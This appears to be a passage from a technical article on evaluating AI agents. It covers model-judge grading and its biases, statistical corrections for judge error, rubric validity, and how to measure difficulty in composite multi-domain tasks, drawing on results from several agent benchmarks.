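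- **Source check.** A model compares the agent's factual claims with the live web pages it cites. In the studio task, these are the listings that give the rent and the date the property becomes available. If a page won't load, the claim counts as unverified, not false.
- **Scored rubric.** A model judge assesses the rest, such as whether the recommendation makes the trade-offs clear.

The rubric divides the result into an average of 4.3 components and describes what earns a score of 1, 3 or 5 on each. The developers tried it on good and bad pilot results and revised it until it accepted valid alternatives and penalised known failures. The judge receives the findings from the program tests and source checks before scoring the components. A single bad finding doesn't automatically fail the task, because one dead link may matter little to the user.

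To pass, a result needs a weighted average of at least 85% of the maximum, with no component below 3. Suppose a task has four equally weighted components, each scored out of 5. Scores of 5, 5, 4 and 3 average 4.25, which is exactly 85%, so the result passes. Scores of 5, 5, 5 and 2 have the same average but fail because of the 2. Four scores of 4 give 80%, which also fails, although every part is close to complete.

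Agents receive the required submission format only after the user's request, so the request doesn't have to be worded to suit the grader. But a submission in the wrong format scores zero. Across six cheaper configurations, 7.1% of attempts produced no valid file, compared with 0.3% across four strong ones. Some of those attempts may have contained work that a user could have used.

### Testing the grader

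EverydayBench compared its judge, GPT-5.4, with two people who independently scored 72 rubric components. Agreement, measured by a weighted kappa that penalizes larger disagreements more, averaged 0.628 between the judge and the people and 0.642 between the two people. On 90 source checks, the figures were 0.709 and 0.810. The judge can therefore stand in for a person about as well as another person could when scoring the rubric, but somewhat less well when checking sources.

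Even the two people often differed. A one-point difference on one of the four equally weighted components changes the overall score by 5 percentage points, which can turn a pass into a fail. Because the people worked from the same rubric and findings as the judge, their agreement can't reveal a badly chosen criterion or an error that the earlier checks missed.

Huang and colleagues tested the source checks by planting 472 errors in agents' work, such as altered prices, changed names and citations to the wrong page. The grader caught 90.7% of them, with rates from 85.8% for altered values to 97.4% for citations to an unrelated site. It also flagged 14 of 120 unaltered claims, or 11.7%. If 10 of an agent's 100 claims are wrong, a grader with these rates will catch about 9 and wrongly flag 10 or 11 of the 90 correct ones. More than half of its flags will be false alarms, so a single flag is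 not a good reason to fail a task.

Scores can depend heavily on how the judge works. On the same 50 saved attempts, the full grader gave an average of 50%, a judge with the rubric but no separate checks gave 67%, and one with a short general prompt gave 61%. The full grader was the most consistent when regrading the same work, but that doesn't show which average is most accurate.

Delays in grading also affect scores, because the source checks use live pages. When the developers regraded one fixed set of answers, the average score fell from 69.0% to 63.0% after 20 days and to 61.4% after 30. The later scores correctly indicate that a user should no longer act on the old answers, but they understate how useful the answers were when they were written. When three agents did the tasks in separate runs 30 days apart, and each run was graded promptly, their scores did not fall systematically and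 their ranking stayed the same. A fair comparison therefore requires grading each agent's work soon after the agent finishes.

### Results and the pass mark

The developers tested 23 configurations, each combining a model, a harness and a setting, and counted one completed attempt per task. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, both in the Claude Code harness, tied for first place with 42 of 77 tasks (54.5%). GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, in OpenAI's Codex, each passed 38 (49.4%), and the lowest-scoring configuration passed 7. Across all configurations, 32.3% of attempts passed. A score near 50% on 77 tasks has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points, so the gap among the top four configurations could be due to chance.

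Different models led on different types of task. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 9 of 16 look-ups, Fable passed 8 of 12 planning tasks, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each passed 10 of the 13 tasks that involved building something. Each lead over the next-best configuration was a single task.

GPT-5.6 Luna passed 32.5% of tasks in Codex at high reasoning effort and 13.0% in another harness, Qwen Code, at medium effort. The harness may not explain the whole gap, because effort alone can make a large difference. GPT-6 Sol, always in Codex, passed 29.9% at the lowest effort setting and 45.5% at the highest.

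The pass mark has an even larger effect. Opus 5.5 passes 85.7% of tasks when the pass mark is 75%, but 11.7% when it is 95%. The ranking of the 19 main configurations hardly changes between pass marks of 75% and 90%. The developers chose 85% without basing it on users' reports of when they were satisfied. EverydayBench is therefore better evidence of which agent does better work than of how often users would be satisfied.

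### When automatic checks are wrong

Program tests can also misjudge work that has several valid forms. SWE-bench takes its tests from the original software projects. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that the projects' programmers wrote many of these tests to validate one specific change, so a different but correct fix can fail. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified came from those that passed the screening, but a later audit found that 26 of the 500 had tests that accepted wrong solutions.

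Checks written by models can reject many valid solutions. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the instructions and environments of 222 agent tasks and had them write programs to judge solutions. The researchers then ran each program on hidden solutions already known to be valid or invalid. Depending on the model, the programs accepted 21.1% to 70.2% of the valid solutions and rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of the invalid ones. In one banking task, a program rejected every valid solution because its list of permitted tools omitted a harmless look-up.

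A benchmark developer could easily find most of these mistakes. In the records of nine models, programs that rejected every solution they were given caused 88% to 96% of the wrong rejections. Running each program on one solution known to be correct would expose these programs. Running it on a second valid solution that uses a different approach would expose some of the rest.

Yin and colleagues also found defects in the benchmarks they had borrowed from, and dropped 45 of their original 267 tasks. These included all 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, 35 of which they dropped because the software that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

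A model can help find such defects before release. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, which gives a model a task's instructions, reference solution, grader and environment and asks it to look for contradictions. In ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, BenchGuard found 12 defects that the benchmark's developers confirmed. One task required a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the grader searched for the drugs' names, so an agent that followed the instructions would have failed.

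Experts had separately identified 24 problems in 50 biology tasks from another benchmark. Five models together found 20 of them for less than $15, while the best single model found 13. The models produced 383 findings in total, including duplicates and minor warnings, so people still have to decide which ones are real.

Work can also pass tests without being ready to use. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Research Update* (2025) that an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large software projects and passed the projects' tests 38% of the time. METR staff reviewed 15 of its submissions and judged none ready to use, though four had passed all the tests. Typical problems were missing documentation and too few new tests. The staff estimated that the four would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix, while the projects' own developers had taken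 an average of 1.3 hours to do the tasks.

That sample was tiny, and METR's staff were not the people who decide what the projects accept. In METR's follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written ones.

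METR allowed for this inconsistency by dividing the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get 50%. After this adjustment, the tests' pass rates were still 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rates, compared with 35 points without it. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to respond to feedback, so the result is better evidence about the tests than about what current models can do.

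### Biases of model judges

A model judge can accept any valid form of a result, but features unrelated to quality may also affect its judgments. A developer can test for this by changing one feature at a time.

| Possible bias | Test |
|---|---|
| Favouring an answer because of its position | Judge each pair twice, swapping the order |
| Favouring long answers | Add padding with no new content, or attach a long answer to the wrong question |
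| Favouring answers from the same model or model family | Compare the judge's verdict on an answer with other judges' verdicts on the same answer |
| Overlooking errors | Plant known errors, and include unaltered answers as controls |

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment in which long medical answers still received high scores when paired with the wrong questions. The paper's own study tested whether models favour their own answers when acting as judges. Eight models answered 620 questions from doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote each one.

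For each answer, the researchers subtracted the rank given by the judge that wrote it from the average rank given by the other seven. If a judge ranks its own answer second and the others rank it 3.5 on average, the bias is 1.5 positions. Because all the judges rank the same answer, a model doesn't appear biased just for writing good answers. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 positions. Showing the judges who wrote each answer reduced the bias by only about 0.09, so hiding the names doesn't remove it.

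Precise criteria don't remove the bias either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used criteria that a program can check, such as "no commas" or a software test, so the correct verdict was always known. On the software tests, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. But its verdicts were 97% accurate overall, so this ratio may come from fairly few mistakes.

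On HealthBench, self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 rated itself about 4 points higher than a panel of judges did. Some judges, including two Llama models, showed no self-preference. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias without eliminating it. Criteria about communication were more prone to the bias than criteria about accuracy, and criteria that describe a fault were more prone to it than those that describe a merit.

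OpenAI made EverydayBench's judge and the models in 18 of the 23 configurations. A bias towards OpenAI's models can't explain why two Claude models came first, but it could have narrowed their lead.

### How a judge's errors shift a score

Let T be an assistant's true success rate, a the share of bad results that the judge passes, and b the share of good results that it fails. The expected score is

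score = T(1 − b) + (1 − T)a

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that passes 30% of bad results and fails 10% of good ones.

| True success rate | Score from the judge |
|---|---|
| 20% | 42% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 84% |

This judge scores weak assistants too high, because they produce many bad results that it can pass by mistake, and scores strong ones too low. It also shrinks the differences between assistants, so if an assistant's actual success rate rose from 50% to 60%, its score would rise by only 6 points.

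A developer can estimate a and b by having people grade some of the same results, then solve the formula for T:

T = (score − a) / (1 − a − b)

With a score of 60%, this gives (0.6 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 50%, the true rate. But the correction increases the uncertainty. Suppose the benchmark has 100 tasks, and people have graded another 100 good and 100 bad results to measure the judge's errors. The corrected 50% has a margin of error of about 18 points either way, compared with about 10 for an error-free grader.

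A judge that is more lenient with one assistant than another can reverse their ranking, and correcting the scores for the judge's errors can make this worse if the error rates were measured on only one assistant. Suppose the judge passes 30% of assistant A's bad results but only 10% of B's, and fails 10% of good results from either. If A's true success rate is 50% and B's is 55%, their scores will be 60% and 54%. Correcting both scores with the error rates measured on A gives A its true 50% but gives B 40%. This widens A's false lead from 6 points to 10, although B is actually 5 points ahead.

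Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports a reversal like this on real exam questions. The quantity 1 − a − b is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that can't tell good answers from bad. For one judge grading biology questions, this value was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. Developers should measure a judge's error rates separately for each assistant they compare, unless they have shown that the rates are similar. If 1 − a − b is close to zero, they need a better judge, because dividing by it magnifies every error in the estimates.

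### Whose standard a rubric measures

All of these corrections treat people's verdicts as the truth. If those people follow a rubric, a perfectly corrected score still measures how well the work meets that rubric, whether or not users would agree with it.

A rubric can safely include some criteria that users don't state. In one EverydayBench task, the user plans to buy a small cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, for short-term rental and wants a quick check of the market. The rubric gives credit for finding out whether local rules allow such rentals. The user doesn't ask about this, but almost any buyer would want to know because the plan depends on it.

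Some reference solutions depend on the task author's own choices. BenchGuard found a biology task whose reference solution adjusted for patients' sex, although the question did not call for this. Leaving the adjustment out would also be reasonable, but it would give a different answer. Such differences are normal in creative work. *The Human Creativity Benchmark* collected 15,000 judgements from professionals in five creative fields. They tended to agree on technical correctness and on whether a layout drew attention to the right things, but to disagree on aesthetic direction and how much risk to take with an idea.

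A rubric that accepts only one answer to a matter of taste can give the worse assistant a higher score. Suppose 60% of users want a formal letter and 40% want a friendly one, and each user's past letters show their preference. The rubric requires a formal letter every time. Assistant A always writes formally, so it scores 100% but satisfies 60% of users. Assistant B reads the past letters and gets the tone right for 90% of users in each group. It satisfies 90% of users overall but scores 58%, because it writes formally 58% of the time.

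The developer could avoid this by making the criterion "matches the tone of the user's past letters". The developer could also let the person who made the request write the rubric, as OpenAI did for LifeVal. The score then reflects what that person wanted, although other people with the same request may want something else.

A developer can test whether a rubric reflects the preferences of users in general by showing pairs of results to people who might make the request, without showing them the rubric. If two users choose the same result 80% of the time, and the result that scores higher on the rubric matches a user's choice 78% of the time, the rubric represents users about as well as another user would. If it matches only 60% of the time, the rubric mostly reflects its author's preferences. If two users agree only 55% of the time, hardly better than chance, no single ranking of the results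 can represent them well. The developer should then report how opinions divided, or add enough about the user to each task that the grader can tell what that user wants.

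## Combining several domains and goals in one task

A composite task joins several goals in one request. For example, someone planning a work trip might write, "book me a flight and hotel for the Denver meeting on the 14th, $700 all in. move anything that clashes, tell Maya when I land and ask her for the March figures. nothing before 9am". This request combines travel, budgeting, calendars and messages. Each goal on its own, such as finding a hotel, is a component task.

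The goals in this request combine in four ways, and each can go wrong differently.

| Combination | In this request | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Independent goals listed together | Booking the trip and asking for the March figures | The agent books the trip but forgets the figures |
| One result feeds the next | The landing time goes into the message to Maya | The agent sends the time of a flight it didn't book |
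| Goals compete for the same budget or time | The flight and hotel share $700 | An expensive flight leaves too little for any hotel |
| One constraint covers several goals | "Nothing before 9am" applies to the flight and to any meeting that moves | The agent moves a meeting to 8:30 |

Some of these goals are easy to test separately. Asking for the March figures needs no changes, and telling Maya the landing time can be a separate task if the developer supplies the time. The flight and hotel are harder to separate. Suppose there are flights at $320, $420 and $520, and hotels at $220, $320 and $420. If the flight and hotel are separate tasks, each with a $700 limit, all six choices pass. But only three of the nine pairs cost $700 or less, so an agent that picked at random would pass both component tasks every time and the composite task a third of the time. The developer could set separate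 limits for the flight and the hotel, but then the developer, not the agent, would make the hardest decision, which is how to divide the budget.

### How common combinations are

Most agent benchmarks contain some tasks that cross domains. In the sample that Wang and colleagues matched to US occupations, 77.1% of tasks involve more than one domain, but only 8.5% involve more than three. Tasks with a valid label average about two domains, so most of the tasks that cross domains probably involve exactly two. The number of skills varies more, with 27.0% of tasks needing one skill and 32.6% needing four or more.

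A task can involve two domains but have only one goal. For example, a request to build a music recommendation system involves both media and computing, but the user wants only the system.

For *DuMateBench*, Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built 200 tasks from sessions on DuMate, a commercial agent platform with millions of users. They labelled each task with one or more of five "scenarios": generating content, coding, editing documents, reading documents and finding information on the web. (The abstract mentions eight scenarios, but the paper's classification and counts use five.) Of the 200 tasks, 159 (79.5%) span at least two scenarios, and 62 span three or more. The total number of labels implies that at most six tasks span four or five.

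These scenarios are task types rather than domains. Content generation applies to 163 of the tasks. It includes writing text, so a request for a short report in Word could count as both content generation and document editing, although the user would see it as a single job.

The 79.5% figure also comes from a selected group of sessions. Niu and colleagues were looking for complex workflows, so they discarded sessions with only one turn or little use of tools or files. For example, if such a filter kept 300 of 1,000 sessions, and 79.5% of those kept and 20% of those discarded combined scenarios, the share among all 1,000 would be 38%.

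The benchmark's builders also merged messages that refined the same request into a single instruction. A user who asked for a table, looked at it and then asked for a chart may therefore appear in the benchmark as someone who asked for both at once. To find out how often users combine goals, a developer would need an unfiltered random sample of requests and two people to list the separate goals in each. The developer should count single messages and whole conversations separately, because goals are easier for an agent to handle when they arrive one at a time.

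### The score to expect if nothing gets harder

A composite task usually has a lower pass rate than its components simply because it offers more chances to fail. Suppose an agent passes each of a task's three components 90% of the time, and passes the whole task only if it passes all three. If the three outcomes are independent, the expected pass rate is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9%, so a drop from 90% to 73% is not evidence that combining the goals made anything harder.

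In practice, failures are rarely independent. An agent that misreads the calendar may choose the wrong flight and also move the wrong meeting. When failures occur together in the same attempts, the composite success rate rises above the 72.9% expected if failures were independent. An agent that uses up its time on the flight may instead neglect the hotel, which spreads failures over more attempts and lowers the rate.

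There are limits to how much this can matter. Each component fails in 10% of attempts, so if no two failures ever coincide, 30% of attempts contain a failure and 70% pass. If the failures always coincide, 90% pass. In general, if p_i is the pass rate of component i, the composite rate P satisfies

1 − Σ (1 − p_i) ≤ P ≤ the smallest p_i

with 0 as the lower limit if the left side is negative. This table assumes that every component has a pass rate of 90%.

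| Number of components | Lowest possible rate | Rate if independent | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 81% | 90% |
| 3 | 70% | 72.9% | 90% |
| 5 | 50% | 59% | 90% |
| 8 | 20% | 43% | 90% |

If an agent passes only 55% of composite tasks with three such components, dependence between failures can't explain the result. Either the components got harder in combination, or the composite task adds a requirement that none of the components has, such as the $700 total.

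The lower limit is also safer than the rate that assumes independent failures when a developer has only average pass rates. Suppose half the composite tasks have three components that always pass, and the other half have three that each pass 80% of the time. The average component rate is still 90%, which gives 72.9% for three independent components. But with independent failures within each task, the two halves would pass 100% and 51.2% of the time, an average of 75.6%. The 70% limit still holds, provided the averages come from the same components that appear in the composite tasks.

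Scores on small benchmarks can fall below the limit by chance. With 20 composite tasks, an observed score of 55% has a standard error of 11 points, which is compatible with a true rate of 70%. With 100 tasks, the standard error falls to 5 points, although the component rates also have errors.

Under all-or-nothing scoring, the baseline is no lower when one result feeds the next, because an attempt with an early mistake has already failed. If the agent books the right flight 90% of the time and writes a correct message in 90% of those cases, the composite rate is 81%, the same as for two independent goals with 90% success rates. A message spoiled by a wrong booking lowers the score further only if the benchmark gives partial credit.

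### Applying the baseline to published results

*PersonaLens* (Zhao, Vania and colleagues, 2025) reports completion rates that allow a rough comparison between single-domain and multi-domain tasks. A model plays a user who asks an assistant for help with one of 86 single-domain tasks or one of 25 tasks that typically involve three to five domains. A multi-domain task might be to book a flight, a hotel and a rental car. A model judge decides whether the assistant completed the task. The results come from 3,283 conversations about single-domain tasks and 813 about multi-domain tasks.

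The two middle columns of this table use each assistant's single-domain rate to calculate what to expect for three and five components.

| Assistant | Single domain | Expected if independent (3 and 5 components) | Lowest possible (3 and 5 components) | Observed, several domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 96% | 88% and 81% | 88% and 80% | 77% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 92% | 77% and 64% | 75% and 58% | 71% |
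| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 75% and 62% | 72% and 54% | 83% |

All three assistants did worse on the larger tasks, but comparing them with the baseline gives a different result for each. Claude 3 Sonnet's 77% is below the lowest possible rate even for five components, so some part of the work got harder. Llama's 83% is higher than the expected rate for three independent components, so there is no sign that combining them made its work harder. Claude 3.5 Haiku's result fits the baseline if most of the tasks have four or five components, but not if most have three.

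Something other than combining domains may have made the multi-domain tasks harder for Claude 3 Sonnet. These tasks were not built from the single-domain ones, so their individual requests may have been harder. They also allowed fewer turns per domain. A conversation about one domain could last 20 turns, while one about five domains could last only 30, an average of six per domain. The assistants tested are old, so the table is more useful as an example of the method than as evidence about current models.

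The baseline of multiplying single-scenario pass rates is even less informative for *VitaBench*, which has 300 tasks in a single scenario (delivery, in-store services or travel) and 100 that cross scenarios. o3, the best model in its main results, passed 53.5% of delivery tasks, 53.5% of in-store tasks, 37.8% of travel tasks and 30.0% of cross-scenario tasks. Multiplying any two of the single-scenario rates gives 29% or less, so o3's cross-scenario rate is slightly above the baseline.

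This doesn't mean that crossing scenarios helped, because the cross-scenario tasks are not made from the single-scenario tasks, which often have several goals of their own. A cross-scenario task could include a simple restaurant booking that is far easier than a typical in-store task.

Other differences between the tasks could explain most of the gap. The table shows averages over all the models tested, along with the number of points in a task that require reasoning and the number of tools available.

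| VitaBench tasks | Success rate | Reasoning points | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-store services | 42.1% | 5.6 | 24 |
| Delivery | 38.0% | 7.4 | 20 |
| Travel | 20.7% | 9.7 | 38 |
| Cross-scenario | 16.2% | 10.3 | 66 |

Travel tasks stay within one scenario, but their success rate is only 4.5 points higher than that of the cross-scenario tasks, and they need almost as much reasoning. A long travel task may therefore be nearly as hard as one that crosses scenarios, so the fall from 42.1% to 16.2% is weak evidence that crossing scenarios adds a difficulty of its own.

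A single hard component can also produce a misleading trend. *T1-BENCH* (Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 11 customer service domains, such as flights, hotels and bars, and on 14 combinations of them: six pairs, four sets of three, two sets of four, one set of eight and one of all eleven. Pass rates fell steeply as the number of domains rose, and no model passed any task with eight or eleven domains.

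Models rarely passed food and dining tasks, even when these weren't combined with other domains. The average pass rate for a single attempt was 2.3%, compared with 67.5% for bars. Winata and colleagues think this is because food and dining has 15 tools, far more than any other domain. A composite task can't have a higher pass rate than its hardest component unless that component gets easier in combination, so models should pass combinations that include food and dining at most about 2.3% of the time.

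Food and dining appears in two of the six pairs of domains, two of the four sets of three, one of the two sets of four, and both of the largest sets. The largest sets would have had pass rates close to zero even if combining domains added no difficulty. They also have only five tasks each, and the developers deliberately made those tasks more ambiguous. A fairer test of the trend would exclude every combination with food and dining, but only four pairs, two sets of three and one set of four would remain.

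### Success on the parts of a larger task

Researchers can also detect added difficulty by measuring how often agents complete the parts of a composite task. *Benchmarking General Mobile Assistants in Challenging Real-World Scenarios* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) sorts 300 phone tasks into four tiers. Atomic tasks need one operation, and compositional tasks need several, typically in one app. Cross-application tasks use information from one app in another. Realistic tasks spread incomplete or conflicting information over four to seven apps. Programs check each task's subtasks, which are milestones such as drafting an email or completing a purchase.

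| Tier | Number of tasks | Qwen3.8-Max: tasks completed | Qwen3.8-Max: subtasks completed | Claude Opus 4.7: tasks completed | Claude Opus 4.7: subtasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic | 73 | 93% | 94% | 88% | 88% |
| Compositional | 129 | 71% | 85% | 65% | 78% |
| Cross-application | 78 | 53% | 71% | 37% | 56% |
| Realistic | 20 | 10% | 38% | 15% | 45% |

Adding components of equal difficulty lowers the share of tasks completed but not the share of subtasks. The fall in Qwen3.8-Max's subtask rate from 94% to 71% therefore needs another explanation. The subtasks in the higher tiers may be harder, early mistakes may cause later subtasks to fail, or the agent may lose track of what it has found or still has to do. Each tier contains different tasks, so these figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

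The realistic tier is also too small to compare models, because a single task changes a model's score by 5 percentage points.

### The same tasks, whole and split

In *Atomic-to-Compositional Generalization for Mobile Agents with A New Benchmark and Scheduling System*, Guo, Miao and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating the effect of combination by giving phone agents the same tasks in two forms. The agent received either the whole request or self-contained instructions that a person had split it into, which the agent carried out separately.

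| Agent | Independent goals: whole | Independent goals: split | One result feeds the next: whole | One result feeds the next: split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3A | 55% | 70% | 60% | 93% |
| Mobile-Agent-v2 | 40% | 45% | 27% | 47% |
| Mobile-Agent-E | 35% | 45% | 27% | 47% |
| UI-TARS | 10% | 45% | 13% | 80% |

A fifth agent, OS-Atlas, completed almost nothing in either form. (Some of the overall figures in the paper don't follow from these separate results, which are therefore safer to use.)

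The percentages are consistent with 20 tasks with independent goals and 15 in which one result feeds the next. Since the percentages for the whole and split versions fit the same task counts, a split task probably also counts as a success only if every part succeeds. If so, the split score already accounts for the extra chances to fail, and we can compare the two columns without assuming that the parts fail independently.

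When the tasks were split, M3A completed three more of the 20 independent tasks and five more of the 15 linked tasks, though the difference on the independent tasks could easily be chance. UI-TARS completed seven more independent tasks and ten more linked ones. UI-TARS could see only its last five screenshots, and it often started one part of a task, switched to another and went back without finishing either.

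The larger gains on linked tasks suggest that agents have trouble carrying results from one part to the next, but splitting the request also removed other difficulties. The person who split it decided the order and maintained the context, so the agent didn't have to work out what to do next or remember why. The results therefore measure the combined effect of all these difficulties, not just that of carrying information between parts.

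How much agents struggle with composite tasks depends partly on the harness. Guo and colleagues built a scheduler that splits requests automatically and stores intermediate results. With it, M3A completed 27 of the 35 tasks, compared with 20 without it and 28 when a person split the requests. The average cost of a step rose from 3.7 to 4.0 cents. A developer whose agent struggles with composite tasks should therefore try another harness before blaming the model. The agents in this study used GPT-4o or much smaller models, so the gaps may be very different for current models.

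### What composite tasks newly measure

Composite tasks can test whether an agent carries information across domains, keeps track of unfinished goals and makes sensible trade-offs. They also tend to be longer, involve more tools and contain harder parts, all of which can lower scores even if the agent has no trouble combining domains and goals.

Zhu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence about carrying information from one step to later ones. They ran the model Qwen3.7-Plus on the same phone tasks while changing what its harness kept from earlier steps, and measured the share of subtasks completed.

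| What the harness kept | Atomic | Compositional | Cross-application | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two latest screenshots and all earlier reasoning | 80.4% | 69.8% | 51.9% | 11.0% |
| Two latest screenshots only | 80.4% | 57.1% | 43.0% | 6.9% |
| Two latest screenshots, all earlier reasoning and captions of older screenshots | 78.3% | 70.7% | 51.5% | 34.6% |

Deleting the earlier reasoning made no difference on atomic tasks but lowered scores by about 13 points on compositional tasks and 9 on cross-application tasks. The model, tools and tasks were the same, so the larger tasks depend on memory in a way the atomic ones don't. Length may be part of the reason, since a long task with a single goal also requires memory of earlier steps. Captions helped only on the realistic tasks, and there were only 20 of those, so a few tasks could account for much of the gain.

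The evidence about keeping track of goals is weaker. Zhu and colleagues also had the harness maintain a list of requirements and progress. When the harness kept only one screenshot, the list raised the subtask rate from 72.8% to 84.3% on atomic tasks and from 61.7% to 74.9% on compositional ones. The gains are about the same size, so the list seems to help with single operations too. On cross-application tasks, the list helped when the harness kept one or two screenshots but slightly reduced scores when it kept four or more.

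A constraint that the user states only once is easier to study because a benchmark can grade it separately. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) simulates 35 services, including Gmail, Slack and Stripe. In one task, a user wants to move a family dinner and asks the agent to reply to her husband's email. She hasn't said what time she prefers, so the agent has to ask. Under a standing instruction, the agent must also text her husband after replying so that he checks his email.

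The benchmark crosses these two complications to give four settings.

| | No extra instructions | Extra instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Request contains or points to everything needed | 100 tasks | 97 tasks |
| Only the user has some of the information | 100 tasks | 99 tasks |

These counts cover the public tasks, and a hidden set has another 100 in each setting. Across 12 models and five harnesses, 30.6% of the failed attempts in the two settings with extra instructions produced the right result but broke an instruction. A grader that checked only the result would have passed them. In the setting with missing information and no extra instructions, agents ended 29.5% of attempts without consulting the user. Of those attempts, 4.7% succeeded, compared with 50.5% of those in which the user replied.

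Subtracting scores between the four settings does not measure how much each complication, or both together, lowers scores, because the same tasks do not appear in all four. The task writers also had to make each task hard enough that a reference model failed it without help. In the settings with extra instructions, they started from tasks the model could solve and added instructions until it failed. The scores therefore partly reflect how many instructions the writers added. If adding instructions made tasks much harder, a writer could stop sooner, and the score would not show the added difficulty.

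Running other models on each discarded starting point, and again on the task with the writer's added instructions, would measure the effect of the instructions on those tasks. The same comparison would overstate the effect for the reference model, because the writers chose instructions that it failed to follow.

None of these comparisons isolates trade-offs between goals that compete for the same money or time. Guo and colleagues' classification, for example, covers independent goals, goals whose results are used in later ones, and goals that require reasoning between steps, but it has no separate category for goals that share a budget.

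### A matched design

A developer can separate the effect of combining domains and goals from the effects of length, tools and harder parts by running the same components in several versions that each add one difficulty. The results in this table are invented.

| Version | Difficulty added | Tasks with every part correct |
|---|---|---|
| Each part alone, with correct inputs and only the tools it needs | None | 73% |
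| Each part alone, with all the tools and files of the full task | More tools and distractions | 69% |
| All parts in one session, one message at a time, with correct inputs | Length | 64% |
| The same session, but the agent has to find and use its own earlier results | Carrying information | 58% |
| The original request | Identifying and keeping track of the goals | 48% |

The total fall is 25 points, of which 9 come from tools and length. If a benchmark compared only the first and last versions, researchers would attribute all 25 points to combination. The parts are the same in every version, so harder parts can't explain any of the fall.

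In the first two versions, the agent attempts the parts in separate runs. The developer should multiply the pass rates of the parts within each task and then average these products over tasks, because multiplying the overall averages introduces an error. The grading criteria, the model and the number of steps allowed for each part should stay the same in every version.

Tasks whose goals share a budget or constraint need extra versions. For the Denver trip, one version could allow $450 for the flight and $250 for the hotel, and another could allow $700 for the two together. The grader should check the $700 total in both versions. If the agent does well with separate limits but often overspends with the shared one, its problem is the trade-off between flight and hotel. Similarly, one version could repeat "nothing before 9am" with each goal, and another could state it once.

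A developer also has to run each version several times. In MultiVerse, two runs of the same model on the same task in the same harness had different outcomes 21.7% of the time. If a developer ran two equally hard versions of 100 tasks once each, about 22 tasks would pass in one version and fail in the other, and a net difference of up to about 9 points could be due to chance. With five runs of each version, that margin falls to about 4 points. In the invented example, a developer could not reliably detect the effect of the tools, the length or the need to carry information from a single run of each version.

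### Whether the combinations resemble users' own

The matched design shows why an agent fails at a composite task, but not whether anyone would ask for that combination. The VitaBench developers wrote each task by merging several real user requests, though perhaps no single user ever wanted all of them at once. Guo and colleagues wrote 20 initial tasks, used language models to produce more and then edited the results. Winata and colleagues built their smaller combinations around plausible pairings and travel plans, but the largest combines requests from all eleven domains, including ones for a cruise, a kayak rental and a dessert shop.

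Yang and colleagues had each MultiVerse task writer draw two to seven services at random, which spread the tasks over many services. If all 35 services were equally likely, even a draw of seven would include both Gmail and Google Calendar only 3.5% of the time. Users probably need those two together far more often, as Meta's findings about its assistant Muse suggest. The writers could leave out services that didn't fit, so the finished tasks probably make more sense than the random draws.

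Random combinations can make a benchmark too easy or too hard. Users often combine goals because the goals are related. For example, a travel date affects the flight, the hotel and the calendar, and an agent has to keep all three consistent. If a developer pairs a refund with a playlist, the agent may only have to complete two unrelated jobs. If the developer invents a connection between them, the agent may have to follow clues that no user would leave. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, the agent works out what to buy from a poll in a chat app, finds the budget in an email, compares products and schedules the delivery. This could happen with an office gift, but a user who knows the budget would usually state it.

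Usage records can show which domains users tend to combine. Suppose 20% of requests involve email and 10% involve a calendar. If the two were unrelated, 2% of requests would involve both. If 6% do, the pair is three times as common as chance would predict, and the benchmark's developer can compare that ratio with the benchmark's own. The developer should also label a few hundred real composite requests by how their goals combine. A benchmark could include the right pairs of domains but consist mostly of tasks with independent goals, while most users want the result of one goal to be used in the next.

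Real sessions, like those behind DuMateBench, contain combinations of domains and goals that users chose. But merging a user's messages into one request can change the task. Someone who asks for a hotel only after seeing the price of the flight has already decided part of the trade-off between them, whereas an agent that receives both goals at once has to decide all of it. The developer can preserve this sequence of decisions by keeping the messages separate and in order, and having a simulated user send each new message after seeing the agent's reply to the previous one.

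## Scoring composite tasks

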